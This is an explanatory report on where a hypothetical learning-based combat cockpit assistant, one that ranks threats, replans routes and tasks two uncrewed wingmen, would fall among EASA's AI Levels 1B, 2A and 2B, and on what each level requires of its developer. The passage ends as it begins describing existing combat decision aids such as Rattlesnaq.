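# Classifying a learning-based tactical cockpit assistant under EASA's AI Levels 1B, 2A and 2B

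## EASA's AI levels and the combat assistant to be classified

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is the EU's civil aviation safety regulator. Under Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, known as the Basic Regulation, it certifies aircraft and equipment and drafts technical rules for airlines, pilots, maintenance firms and air traffic control. Since 2021 it has also issued successive versions of a Concept Paper on artificial intelligence, which sorts AI systems into levels according to how a system and its human user divide decisions, actions and authority. The levels range from systems that supply information to a person who makes every decision to systems that decide and act without human supervision.

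A tactical cockpit assistant uses machine learning to help a combat pilot make mission decisions or to carry out mission tasks. EASA does not regulate military aircraft, so developers do not have to classify such an assistant under its AI levels, and there is no known public EASA ruling on one. Any level assigned to a combat assistant is therefore an interpretation of EASA's text. This interpretation takes some care because one assistant can advise the pilot, act for the pilot and divide work with the pilot within the same minute.

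### What kind of document the Concept Paper is

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The 283-page document is meant to give developers an early view of what EASA may expect from them and to set a baseline that later rules can build on. It is guidance, not law. EASA states in the foreword that the text "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance", and in a disclaimer that nothing in it guarantees final approval. However, EASA says it may refer to the material in a particular project through a Certification Review Item, a document in which the agency and a developer record how they will handle a technical question that existing rules leave open.

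Most of the guidance consists of numbered objectives for the applicant, the organisation seeking approval. Under Objective CL-01, the applicant should classify the system and give adequate justification. The authority then reviews the proposed level and its justification.

Issue 02 covers Levels 1 and 2 but not Level 3. It includes supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which the examples have no labels. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties for its actions. It applies only to models that are frozen at approval, so it also excludes systems that keep learning in service.

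The gap on reinforcement learning does not affect the assistant's level. Classification is part of what EASA calls the trustworthiness analysis. EASA states that the objectives in that part apply to every learning approach, including reinforcement learning. The gap could still be a problem for a combat assistant, since trial and error in a simulator is a natural way to train software that plans routes or directs aircraft. An applicant could use Issue 02 to work out the level of an assistant trained this way but would find no guidance there on how to assure its training.

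### The levels and their source

EASA began with three general levels based on the aviation industry's forecasts. Manufacturers expected to start with assisting functions, move to closer teaming between people and machines, and then seek more autonomy. EASA's later work on human factors led it to split Level 2 into 2A and 2B. Issue 02 defines the resulting levels as follows.

| AI level | Function allocated to the system | Authority of the end user |
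|---|---|---|
| 1A: human augmentation | Automation support to information acquisition or information analysis | Full |
| 1B: human assistance | Automation support to decision-making | Full |
| 2A: human-AI cooperation | Directed decision and automatic action implementation | Full |
| 2B: human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decision and action implementation | Partial |
| 3A: safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decision and action implementation | Limited, upon alerting |
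| 3B: non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decision and action implementation | Not applicable |

The end user is the person who operates with the AI system, in this case the pilot. EASA uses "authority" to mean the ability to make decisions without approval from the other member of the team, not legal responsibility. At Levels 1 and 2, EASA treats accountability as unchanged from current practice, even where the end user has only partial authority.

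EASA illustrates the levels with civil examples. A system that suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or amends, is at Level 1B. An assistant that configures the aircraft for landing after the pilot has decided to land is at 2A. A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew, which can talk with the human pilot in ordinary language and redistribute the work between them, is at 2B. The 3A example is an operator who oversees a fleet of drones and ends the flight of one after an alert.

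The middle column of the table comes from research on automation that predates machine learning in the cockpit. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They started from a four-stage account of how people process information and matched each stage with a function that a machine can perform:

- information acquisition, which means sensing and registering input data;
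- information analysis, which covers working memory and inference;
- decision-making, the selection of one option from several;
- action implementation, the execution of the choice.

When a radar starts transmitting near an aircraft, a receiver picks up the signal (acquisition). Someone or something then works out what kind of radar it is and what it can reach (analysis), chooses to turn north rather than descend (decision), and turns the aircraft (action). A machine can do any of these steps, and a person can do the rest. The model also allows for degrees of automation, from low to high, within each function. It therefore describes a system as a profile of four settings, which can be high for analysis and low for action.

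EASA reached its own table in two further moves. It took over a distinction from HARVIS, a European research project that had adapted the model in 2019, between automation that supports a human who performs a function and automation that performs the function automatically. It then divided the automatic functions according to the hold that the end user keeps on them:

- Directed. The end user can actively monitor the system's tasks, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. The end user has full authority.
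- Supervised. The end user can actively monitor the tasks and intervene in every action, but the system takes some decisions and carries out some actions in relative independence, while the two keep a shared awareness of the situation. The end user has partial authority.
- Safeguarded. The end user oversees the system and can override selected decisions and actions when safety or security requires it, upon an alert. The end user has limited authority, and may go back to partial or full authority depending on events and on how the applicant has described the operation.
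- Non-supervised. No end user takes part in the operation, so nobody can override the system.

The table separates the levels by two different criteria. Levels 1A and 1B differ in which human function the system supports. From 2A upward, the system always takes on some mix of decision and action, and the levels differ mainly in how closely a person controls it. Choosing between 1B and 2A for an assistant therefore depends mostly on what the system does, while choosing between 2A and 2B depends mostly on what the pilot can check and what the system may decide without the pilot's approval.

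Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens describe a system by its profile across four functions. EASA replaces this profile with a single label, the AI level, which records the highest capability the system has in its interaction with the end user. The AI level is static. EASA contrasts it with levels of automation, which can change during a flight as the aircraft enters a new phase or equipment fails. A system that can act at 2B therefore keeps that level even while it only offers advice. EASA instructs applicants who are unsure between two levels to assume the higher one.

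### The terms in which an applicant describes a system

The level depends on a description that the applicant must write first, following an order set by Issue 02. The applicant lists the end users, with their roles, responsibilities and expected skills, and identifies the goals and tasks of each that involve the AI system. The applicant then decides what counts as "the system", describes how people will operate it and analyses its functions. Classification begins only after these steps. However, the first step already requires the applicant to state whether each end user's teaming with the system amounts to none, cooperation or collaboration, which answers part of the classification question before anyone consults the table.

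For EASA, a goal is a predefined higher-level purpose toward which the team works, and a task is a discrete and complete activity. A high-level task is a group of tasks that serves a goal, described at the highest level of interaction between the human and the system. In EASA's example, the goal is "manage flight profile" and the high-level task is "descend the aircraft". The system controls speed with the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot controls attitude and trim. Either the pilot or the system can hold a given task, but never both at once, and a task can pass from the pilot to the system during the flight.

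EASA classifies high-level tasks. It tells applicants not to divide a system into small functions for classification, because some small functions run without any human attention and would raise the level without good reason. The classification excludes work that the human does alone and work done by subsystems that contain no machine learning.

The allocation scheme is the set of all tasks that may go to either the end user or the system, and the allocation pattern is the set of tasks that the system holds at a particular moment. EASA gives the example of a system that manages altitude. Its scheme might include flaps, thrust and the autopilot's reference altitude, but nothing unrelated to altitude. Its pattern might be speed alone in the cruise, but flaps, ailerons and thrust as well in the initial climb. The scheme is fixed at both Level 2A and Level 2B, while the pattern is predefined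 at 2A and dynamic at 2B.

That difference is part of a broader one between what EASA calls cooperation (Level 2A) and collaboration (Level 2B). In cooperation, the system works under direction to help the end user achieve their own goal. In collaboration, the system and the end user work toward a shared goal and can change strategy and task allocation in real time. Collaboration also calls for shared situation awareness, a common picture of what is going on. EASA notes that a machine strictly has only a "situation representation", not awareness, but uses "situation awareness" for ease of reading.

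The concept of operations, or ConOps, describes who will use the system, for which high-level tasks, under what conditions and with what division of tasks. It includes scenarios, which EASA defines as sequences of actions that follow a triggering event in a given context. These scenarios have to cover both normal operation and degraded modes, in which the system does not perform as expected. Two applicants with identical software could write different ConOps. The table classifies the system by its capability, but an authority would consult the ConOps to find out how that capability would be used.

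### Versions and current status

EASA released the first issue in December 2021 as *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*. It covered only assistance, and EASA meant it as a baseline for the higher levels. EASA (2023) released a draft of the second issue for comment on 24 February 2023. The final text of Issue 02, released on 6 March 2024, added the guidance on Level 2 and the distinction between cooperation and collaboration.

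EASA has since started formal rulemaking alongside the Concept Paper, under task RMT.0742. The task responds to the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force on 1 August 2024 and whose Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02 and divide it into four parts: a general framework that answers the AI Act, generic means of compliance and guidance to go with it, adaptations for the aviation domains that Article 108 names, and adaptations for other domains such as aerodromes. The regulations due for amendment are all civil and range from initial airworthiness and air operations to aircrew licensing and drones.

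The first product of that task was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which EASA opened to public comment on 10 November 2025. EASA describes the draft as a new set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that it covers Levels 1 and 2. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, lists classification among its subjects, along with risk assessment and human-centred design. If EASA adopts the proposal, the levels will move from a concept paper into regulatory material.

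That has not happened yet. In September 2026 AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the comment period on the proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet issued its responses. EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for each aviation domain. It had not appeared by the time of the AVweb article, and there has been no public sign of it since.

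EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit base of logic and knowledge. It also extends the guidance to Level 3, where the end user may be remote or absent. It is the last Concept Paper EASA foresees under its current AI roadmap.

The draft also adds a Level 0 below the existing levels. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors in September 2026, EASA (2026) called it "non-decisional information automation" and described it as AI that gathers and analyses information with no direct end-user interaction and no link to decision-making. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the draft's opening chapters, the boundary between Levels 0 and 1 depends only on whether an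 end user interacts with the system directly. A program that cleans up sensor data in the background would be a candidate for Level 0. The new level does not change the boundaries between 1B, 2A and 2B.

By the same account, the draft keeps sub-levels 1A to 3B and their general meaning but changes the use of one term. Issue 02 uses "human-AI teaming" for all of Level 2, while the draft, as mefby reports it, uses the phrase only for 2B. A developer who advertises "human-AI teaming" may mean either, so the phrase alone does not establish a system's level.

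EASA's download page still lists the document as "Proposed Issue 3", and no final version appears to have followed. If this draft takes as long as the last one, the final text would come out around the middle of 2027. That would fit the plan in Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* from November 2025, which puts both Issue 03 and the rulemaking task in a consolidation phase from 2024 to 2027.

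Issue 02 is therefore the text to classify by. It is the latest version EASA has finished, and the rulemaking builds on it. The rest of this report uses its definitions and boundaries except where a passage names the draft. The draft could still change the level of a system close to a boundary, so a classification made today may need review when the final Issue 03 appears.

### A hypothetical assistant

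Issue 02 tests its guidance on use cases that include a visual landing system, an automatic taxi system studied with Boeing, and a virtual co-pilot named Proxima. None of them involves combat, so a military cockpit needs its own example. The example that follows is invented, and is simple enough to keep in mind but has enough parts to raise the difficulties a real system would.

The aircraft is a single-seat fighter that flies with two uncrewed wingmen. These smaller aircraft carry sensors and jammers and receive their tasks over a data link. The assistant runs on the fighter, and the pilot is its only end user. It contains three machine-learning models, one for each function. The developer trained the models on the ground and froze them before approval, so the assistant does not learn in flight.

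The assistant's first function is to rank threats. It takes in contacts from the fighter's radar and warning receivers, and from other aircraft over the data link. For each contact, it estimates what the object is, whether it is tracking the fighter, and how soon it could attack. It then shows the pilot a list of the contacts in order of danger, with a short reason and a confidence figure beside each one. It updates the list as the contacts move.

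The assistant replans the route when something disrupts the current plan, such as a new contact near the top of the list, less fuel than forecast, or a change in the required arrival time. It computes alternative routes and compares them by fuel, arrival time and exposure to threats. It can display one route or several, and it can also pass a route to the autopilot, which will fly it.

The assistant also assigns tasks to the two wingmen from a fixed list that includes searching an area, jamming a radar, acting as a decoy, holding position and rejoining the fighter. It chooses tasks for each aircraft based on its position, payload and remaining fuel, and it can send the orders over the data link. The list excludes weapon release, which the pilot controls for all three aircraft.

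Civil developers are working on functions similar to the first two. FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial, was one of ten finalists in a competition at EASA's AI conference in September 2026. AVweb reported that it helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. None of EASA's cockpit use cases matches the wingmen as closely. The wingmen also raise the question of where the system ends, which Issue 02 leaves to the definitions used in each domain. For airborne equipment, it cites a definition of a system as a combination of inter-related items arranged to perform a specific function. The example treats the wingmen as separate from the assistant because each flies on a conventional autopilot without machine learning and does what its current order requires. Only choosing and sending the orders counts as the assistant's work, although an applicant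 could use the cited definition to argue that the wingmen are part of the assistant.

A single event can require all the assistant's functions. Suppose that, halfway to the target, a missile radar missing from the mission plan starts to transmit ahead of the fighter. The assistant moves it to the top of the threat list. It computes a route around the radar's reach that uses more fuel and adds four minutes, and a shorter one that is safe only if something jams the radar. It matches the jamming task to the nearer wingman and a search for further radars to the other. The pilot has perhaps twenty seconds before the shorter route is no longer available. Because the functions depend on each other, a mistake in the ranking would affect both the route and the orders to the wingmen.

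In EASA's terms, the goal might be "reach the target area and return", with "respond to threats", "manage the route" and "direct the wingmen" as high-level tasks. The allocation scheme would contain every task the assistant may be assigned under them, down to loading a route into the autopilot or ordering a wingman to jam.

The description so far covers what the assistant can compute and which equipment it can reach, but not the pilot's role between a computation and the resulting turn, or between a match and the resulting order. The developer could build the assistant to work in consent mode, where it acts only after the pilot approves, or in veto mode, where it acts unless the pilot stops it in time. The mode could also differ by function, or the pilot could choose it before take-off. The ConOps would also have to specify whether the assistant may take over a task from the pilot in mid-flight,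 such as handling both wingmen while the pilot evades a missile, and whether it may do so without a request.

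## What a higher level requires of the developer

The AI level affects how much a developer has to build and prove. In Issue 02, EASA varies its objectives according to the AI level and the criticality of the item that contains the machine-learning model. A table in Chapter D shows the lowest AI level at which each objective applies.

EASA requires the trustworthiness analysis for any application, whatever its level, so even the developer of an assistant that only ranks threats would have to carry it out. The analysis has 21 objectives: six on users, tasks and the ConOps (CO-01 to CO-06), one on classification (CL-01), three on safety assessment (SA-01 to SA-03), three on information security (IS-01 to IS-03) and eight on ethics (ET-01 to ET-08). The requirements for 1B, 2A and 2B differ mainly in Section C.4, on human factors.

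### Human-factors objectives at each level

Of the 44 objectives in Section C.4, ten concern explanations to the end user and 34 concern teaming, communication, errors and failures. At Level 1A, EASA relies on existing rules for interface design, such as CS 25.1302, its specification for the flight decks of large aeroplanes. The explanation objectives apply from Level 1B and the others from Level 2. The division below follows the wording of Section C.4, so an applicant would still have to check each entry against the marks in Chapter D.

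| Applies from | Subject and objectives | Number added |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | Explanation to the end user (EXP-10 to EXP-19) | 10 |
| 2A | Situation representation and cross-checks (HF-01, HF-02, HF-04); choice of display, sound or touch (HF-24, HF-25); errors and failures (HF-26 to HF-34) | Up to 14 |
| 2B | Shared situation awareness, argument, detection of poor decisions, reallocation of tasks (HF-03, HF-05 to HF-09) | At least 6 |
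| Level 2, if the system uses speech | Spoken language (HF-10 to HF-16, HF-21 to HF-23) | Up to 10 |
| Level 2, if the system uses gestures | Gesture language (HF-17 to HF-20) | 4 |

The boundary between 2A and 2B is inexact because EASA wrote the teaming objectives, HF-01 to HF-09, with a broad collaborative system in mind. Only the guidance on HF-04 mentions 2A, so HF-01 and HF-02 may apply only at 2B. By this count, a developer whose assistant communicates only through displays and switches would face ten human-factors objectives at 1B, up to 24 at 2A and 30 at 2B.

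At 1B, the pilot makes the decision and needs to understand the system's output well enough to use it. EXP-10 requires the applicant to characterise the need for an explanation of every output relevant to a task. Explanations must be clear (EXP-11), valid (EXP-17) and relevant, meaning that the pilot can use them to judge whether a decision or action is appropriate (EXP-12). EASA suggests that an explanation might include the goal, the contextual factors the system considered, its data sources and any trade-off it made. In the hypothetical assistant, the short reason beside each contact would have to show the pilot why a distant missile radar ranks above a nearer fighter.

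Other objectives cover the amount of detail in explanations (EXP-13), the pilot's ability to adjust it where the system allows (EXP-14) and further explanation on request (EXP-16). EXP-18 calls for training on what to do when the system reports low confidence or inputs outside the conditions it was designed for. EXP-19 calls for timely information about unsafe operating conditions.

Timing, the subject of EXP-15, is likely to be the hardest of these matters in combat. EASA advises that information should come before any decision or action that affects the conduct of the operation, especially when it concerns short-term tactics. But it also notes that a real-time explanation does not help in a time-critical situation and can come afterwards. When a missile radar leaves the pilot twenty seconds to choose a route, the decision is both tactical and time-critical, so the applicant would have to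 choose when to give the explanation and justify that choice. Training can partly solve this problem, because pilots who already know how the system works can interpret its behaviour without an explanation in flight. EASA calls this "latent explainability".

At 2A, the system also acts, so the pilot needs feedback on what it is doing. Under HF-04, the system must be able to request a cross-check when procedures require someone to validate its decision. EASA compares this to the "two man rule", under which a second person checks certain decisions and stays aware of what the first is doing. EASA expects feedback early enough for the end user to double-check or veto any decision or action. If the assistant can send a route to the autopilot, its developer would have to show that a busy pilot can understand the route and stop it in time.

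The 2B objectives require abilities that a 2A assistant could lack. The system must support shared situation awareness (HF-03), identify a suboptimal strategy and argue for a better one (HF-05), and propose alternatives and defend them (HF-08). It must also process a rejection from the end user. In abnormal situations, it must find the root cause of the problem (HF-06). EASA's example is a system that issues air traffic clearances by voice, which should be able to determine that its transmitter has failed and that aircraft are not receiving its messages. For the combat assistant, the equivalent would be detecting that a wingman never received its order to jam.

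HF-07 goes further and requires the system to detect poor decision-making by the pilot under time pressure and give an alert early enough for the pilot to act. EASA suggests stress in the voice as one sign of a hurried decision, but cautions that a decision can only be judged against the goals and the information available at the time. If the pilot took the shorter route while no wingman was jamming the radar, the assistant would have to recognise the danger, but also allow that the pilot might have a reason it cannot detect.

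HF-09 covers changes to the division of work during the flight. In EASA's examples, a pilot hands over communications for the rest of the flight, or asks the system to perform a single check while the pilot is on the radio.

An assistant that talks adds a good deal of work for the developer. A system that uses natural speech must acknowledge what the pilot intends (HF-10), detect possible misunderstandings and misinterpretations (HF-11, HF-12), resolve them (HF-13) and avoid interrupting other conversations (HF-14). The pilot must be able to switch speech off (HF-21), but EASA does not accept a mute button alone, because the information still has to reach the pilot by another channel. EASA also warns that noise and stress, both common in a fighter, can degrade speech recognition. Gestures seem a poor fit, since EASA advises against requiring them when the user's hands are occupied.

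The objectives on errors require the developer to reduce the likelihood of mistakes caused by the interface or by poor coordination between pilot and system (HF-26, HF-27). The system must also tolerate the errors that remain, offer chances to detect them and inform the pilot (HF-28 to HF-30). EASA expects that users may come to depend on reliable systems without understanding their limits, and then make mistakes when those systems fail. Under HF-31 to HF-34, the system must diagnose its own failures, explain them and help to resolve them.

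Over-reliance also appears among the ethics objectives. ET-02 requires the applicant to ensure that the system has "no risk" of creating it. If read literally, that standard would be hard to meet for any assistant reliable enough to be useful. ET-07 and ET-08 concern new skills the pilot will need and old ones the pilot may lose, such as judging threats without a ranked list. Waller's slides show a plan to move over-reliance into the human-factors guidance. They also list some ethics objectives as applying from Level 1 and others only from Level 2, so the ethics work may also grow with the level.

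### Criticality and the limits on machine learning

Criticality is how serious the consequences of a failure would be. The safety assessment determines criticality, which sets the assurance level, and that level governs how rigorously the developer must build and verify an item. For airborne equipment, Chapter D lists development assurance levels from A, the most demanding, to D. Depending on the level, the applicant must satisfy an objective with independent verification, must satisfy it but doesn't need independent verification, or may choose whether to satisfy it.

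EASA describes the AI level as "rather independent" of criticality and notes that even a 1A application could be safety-critical. The hypothetical assistant's threat list is only advice, but a pilot who trusts a list that omits a missile radar could fly into range of the missiles. By contrast, if the assistant automatically sends a wingman to search an empty area, the error might waste only some fuel. The developer would therefore need to work rigorously on the model that ranks threats even at a lower AI level.

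For now, EASA will accept supervised learning only where the machine-learning part of the system contains no items at assurance level A or B. For unsupervised learning, it will accept only items at level D. Its reasons are that operational experience is still limited and that applicants do not yet have accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives. One of these is LM-04, which requires quantifiable generalisation bounds (limits on how far a model's performance on new data may depart from its performance in development). EASA also rules out reducing the assurance level of items within the machine-learning part.

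These limits could exclude a function whatever its AI level. If following a bad route could crash the fighter into a hillside, the safety assessment might assign the route planner assurance level A. Issue 02 would then provide no way to approve the planner, even if it only suggested routes. The developer could add a conventional system that checks each route against the terrain, but the rule against reductions limits how far this could lower the planner's assurance level.

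### An assistant trained by reinforcement learning

Issue 02 has no assurance guidance for reinforcement learning at any level of criticality. Its existing objectives are written for developers who collect data from identified sources (DM-01) and divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing (DM-06). A reinforcement-learning agent produces its own data by acting in a simulator, and the data change as its behaviour changes. Approval would depend on whether the rewards match what the designers want and whether the simulator resembles real combat, but there is no dedicated objective for either question.

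A developer could avoid the gap by using supervised learning, for example by training the route planner on decisions recorded from experienced pilots. The developer could also train an agent by reinforcement learning in a simulator, record its choices and use them as labelled examples for a second model. The second model would be trained by supervised learning, but DM-02-SL requires the labels to meet the project's data quality requirements, so the developer would still have to show that the agent's choices were good. A third option is to negotiate project-specific conditions with the authority, which EASA expects to be necessary for the first AI applications in any case.

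Because learning in service is excluded, the assistant could not adapt by itself, during a mission or between missions, if an opponent changed how its radars transmit. Its developer would have to retrain the model on the ground and submit the new version as a change to the approved design. EASA has said it may need new guidance on when such changes count as major or minor. Until it provides that guidance, a developer cannot easily predict how long approval of an update would take.

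Proposed Issue 03 would fill part of the gap once EASA finalises it. However, EASA has not indicated that it will relax requirements for AI because it improves safety. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA acknowledged that some AI applications bring a "demonstrable safety benefit", either by reducing existing risks or by allowing improvements that conventional methods could not. It did not offer to reduce requirements in return, and it stated that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

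### How the proposed rules use the levels

EASA told Halldale that NPA 2025-07 classifies AI systems by their level of authority and uses safety impact as an additional criterion for adjusting the assurance requirements, as for conventional systems. The proposal also keeps an initial limit on criticality and prohibits continuous learning in operation. Developers would train models offline and introduce updates through a controlled, documented process.

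EASA's proposal covers only supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA intends to extend it later to reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems, hybrid systems and generative AI. A combat assistant that used reinforcement learning to plan routes, or a generative language model to talk to the pilot, would therefore fall outside its current scope even if the assistant's AI level were clear.

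### The incentive to classify low

An applicant has several reasons to prefer a lower classification. The most direct is that 2A and 2B require additional design work. Under SRM-01, a higher AI level also makes it more likely that the system will need a further layer of protection, such as a monitor that disables the AI and hands over to a conventional backup.

The rules may also need to change at 2B. In Issue 02 (March 2024), EASA anticipated that applications at 1A, 1B or 2A would have no effect on the EU's certification framework. For 2B, it expected to need new guidance, possible changes to the certification specifications and revised rules on operating procedures and aircrew. It also thought 2B would probably require breakthroughs in communication and reasoning. AI systems have since become much better at both, but the regulatory work remains.

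A higher level could also mean a longer wait for approval and more opposition. Andrew Mitchell of FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035, and he advised training organisations to concentrate on Level 1 in the short term. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told the same publication that human operators must remain the sole decision-makers. It cautioned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. A 2B label would invite that objection because the end user has only partial authority at that level. These pressures come from civil aviation, but a military authority that adopted EASA's levels together with their objectives would give its own suppliers a similar reason to seek a lower level.

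The applicant also has some means of obtaining a lower level, because it writes the ConOps and proposes the level. It could describe the wingman function as a recommendation that the pilot accepts, even if pilots in practice accept nearly every one without reading it. The authority's review of the justification limits this, as does the rule that an applicant in doubt must assume the higher level. Under that rule, a vague description brings no benefit, because an applicant that cannot show that the route planner belongs at 2A has to meet the objectives for 2B. But the rule depends on someone recognising the doubt, and an applicant that wants the lower level has little reason to admit to any, so the authority would probably have to raise it.

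Choosing the higher level when in doubt also has a drawback. A developer that classified a simple route planner at 2B out of caution would have to meet objectives that require the planner to argue with the pilot and detect poor decisions. These functions would make the planner more complex and harder to verify, perhaps without making it safer. The developer might do better to remove the doubt about the level by changing the design, for example by fixing the division of tasks before take-off or requiring the pilot to approve every order to a wingman.

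## The case for Level 1B: the assistant advises and the pilot decides

The argument for Level 1B is that a tactical assistant changes what the pilot knows and considers but leaves every decision to the pilot. On this reading, the threat list, alternative routes and proposed orders to the wingmen are all inputs to the pilot's decisions.

The argument for Level 1B works only for an assistant that cannot act without the pilot, so that the routes and orders it proposes have no effect until the pilot acts on them. EASA sets the level by a system's full capability. An assistant that can order a wingman to jam a radar without the pilot's approval is therefore above 1B, even on flights where the pilot has switched that ability off.

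### The boundary between 1A and 1B

Level 1A covers any augmentation of the information the end user sees. EASA counts organising incoming information by some criterion, integrating it, and predicting by interpolation or extrapolation as augmentation. Level 1B begins when the system helps the end user choose among several courses of action.

EASA defines Level 1B quite broadly. A system can show only a subset of the possible alternatives and stay at 1B, so an assistant that computes forty routes and displays two is still advising. Two alternatives are enough, and EASA's example is a single suggestion that the user can validate or amend. An assistant that shows one route and a button to accept it could therefore qualify. This helps the case for 1B in combat, since a pilot under attack is unlikely to want a long menu. But it also lets the software do most of the selecting. If the assistant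 computes forty routes and shows one, it has already discarded thirty-nine, and EASA would still treat the pilot's yes or no as the selection.

EASA's cockpit example for 1A is a visual landing system developed by the company Daedalean for small aircraft flying in daylight and good visibility. A camera on the aircraft films the view ahead, and a neural network locates the runway in the image. The display then shows the aircraft's position relative to the runway and how far it is from the glide slope, the planned path of descent. EASA classifies the system as 1A because it provides information "without any suggestion for action or decision-making". However, the response is obvious to a pilot who sees that the aircraft is below the glide slope. A system can apparently provide information that points to an obvious response and remain at 1A, provided it does not suggest the response itself.

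The system in this example also signals when the pilot should abort a landing. This fits the justification less well, because it looks very much like a suggestion for action. EASA does not discuss this function when it assigns the level. That may be because the signal comes from the monitoring software and not from the neural network, since EASA excludes tasks allocated to subsystems without machine learning from the classification. If so, a conventional missile warning system that signals the pilot to turn would not raise the AI level of an assistant installed in the same fighter.

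### EASA's model case: a suggested radio frequency

Air traffic controllers tell crews by voice which radio frequency to use. In EASA's model case for Level 1B, an application recognises the frequency in the controller's speech and suggests it to the pilot, who checks it before the radio is tuned. EASA expects the application to reduce workload or to help a pilot confirm a frequency when the audio is poor. The application acquires information (the radio call), analyses it (speech recognition) and supports a decision (the suggestion). Decision support is the highest of these functions, so the application is Level 1B.

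After the pilot accepts the frequency, either the pilot tunes the radio by hand or the application sends the frequency to the avionics automatically. EASA classifies both versions as Level 1B, but notes that they will need different levels of assessment. If the application exchanges data with the avionics, the applicant has to look further at the validation step, data integrity and security. EASA also states more generally that a Level 1 system may implement actions automatically, depending on the ConOps, and that this does not affect its classification.

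These passages are the best textual support for placing an assistant at 1B when it loads a route that the pilot has accepted, but other passages in Issue 02 count against this classification. Under EASA's definition of 1B, the end user alone implements the selected action, and in its overview of the levels, the end user implements all actions at Level 1. In its landing-configuration example for 2A, the system also acts only after the pilot has decided. An applicant who relied on the radio example would have to show that loading a route is more like tuning a radio than configuring an aircraft for landing.

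The design can make this easier to show. In EASA's example, the application tunes the standby frequency, which the crew does not use until the pilot switches to it. The assistant could similarly load its route as an inactive plan, which the pilot would engage with a separate control. A conventional autopilot would then fly the aircraft, and its work does not count toward the AI level. Orders to the wingmen are more difficult because a wingman starts jamming when it receives the order, and there is no standby setting. The assistant could fill in the order and leave the pilot to transmit it.

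### Threat assessment step by step

Threat assessment is a good test of the boundary because it starts with raw sensor data and can end with something close to an instruction. Suppose again that an unexpected missile radar starts transmitting ahead of the fighter.

The assistant first fuses its tracks. The fighter's warning receiver gives one bearing to a radar, and a wingman's receiver gives another. The assistant works out whether both signals come from the same radar and, if they do, combines the bearings into a position. EASA places this integration of information at Level 1A. Merging two radars into one would be a serious error because it would hide the second from the pilot, but the error would be in the assistant's description of the situation rather than in its advice on what to do.

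The assistant identifies the radar by comparing features of the signal, such as its frequency and pulse pattern, with examples it has learned. It might report an 80 per cent probability that the radar belongs to a certain long-range missile system. This is information analysis, so it also falls under Level 1A. In combat, however, a label such as "hostile" can affect whether the pilot is allowed to fire, which a civil scale does not address.

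The assistant then predicts the reach of the missiles. A missile's range depends on the target's height, speed and direction as well as on the missile itself. The assistant estimates the region in which a missile could hit the fighter and how long the fighter will take to enter it. EASA explicitly names prediction as a 1A function.

Ranking the contacts by danger is the first step that careful readers might classify differently. It could be Level 1A, because EASA lists the organisation of information "according to some criteria" at that level, and danger is a criterion. But no sensor measures danger. Suppose an enemy fighter could fire within 30 seconds with a 20 per cent chance of a hit, while the missile radar's battery could fire within 60 seconds with a 60 per cent chance. The fighter comes first if the assistant ranks by time, and the radar if it ranks by the chance of a hit. The developer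 has to choose the criterion in advance, and the pilot may take the top line as the contact to deal with first.

Even so, a ranked list of dangers does not necessarily recommend a target or a response. It can put a contact at the top without indicating whether to attack, jam, avoid or simply watch it, whereas in the radio example the pilot has a specific proposal to accept or amend.

The answer would be different if the list ordered actions. The training data could cause this without any change to the display. A model trained on which contacts went on to attack ranks them by predicted danger, but a model trained on which contacts experienced pilots engaged first predicts what an expert would do, so its list is a recommended order of engagement even under the heading "threats". A display that automatically selects the top contact as the target for the pilot's weapons would also move the function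 toward 1B or beyond, because the pilot would have to undo that selection to choose another target.

The hypothetical assistant ranks threats using only estimates about the contacts themselves, so its list fits Level 1A better than 1B. An applicant in doubt would still have to assume 1B, and the explanation objectives would then apply even to a product that only ranks threats. The choice doesn't affect the full assistant's overall level, because its route function reaches 1B anyway.

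Recommending a defence is clearly at Level 1B. The assistant selects and proposes a course of action when it advises the pilot to turn north and descend out of the radar's line of sight, or when it displays a longer, safer route beside a shorter one that requires jamming. The pilot can take either route or neither, so the assistant supports the decision but does not make it.

### Rattlesnaq and other aids for combat pilots

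Rattlesnaq, a threat display made by the Swedish company Avioniq, is close to the first function of the hypothetical assistant. BAE Systems has been testing it in a Eurofighter Typhoon simulator. According to the companies' announcement, published by ADS Advance as *BAE Systems trialling Avioniq’s decision aid tech on Typhoon* (2025), the software combines models of missile performance with what Avioniq calls "verifiable AI". It produces a threat boundary, updated as the situation changes, that shows where the aircraft can fly without coming within range of enemy missiles. The display is meant for combat beyond visual range, where pilots fire missiles at opponents they cannot see.

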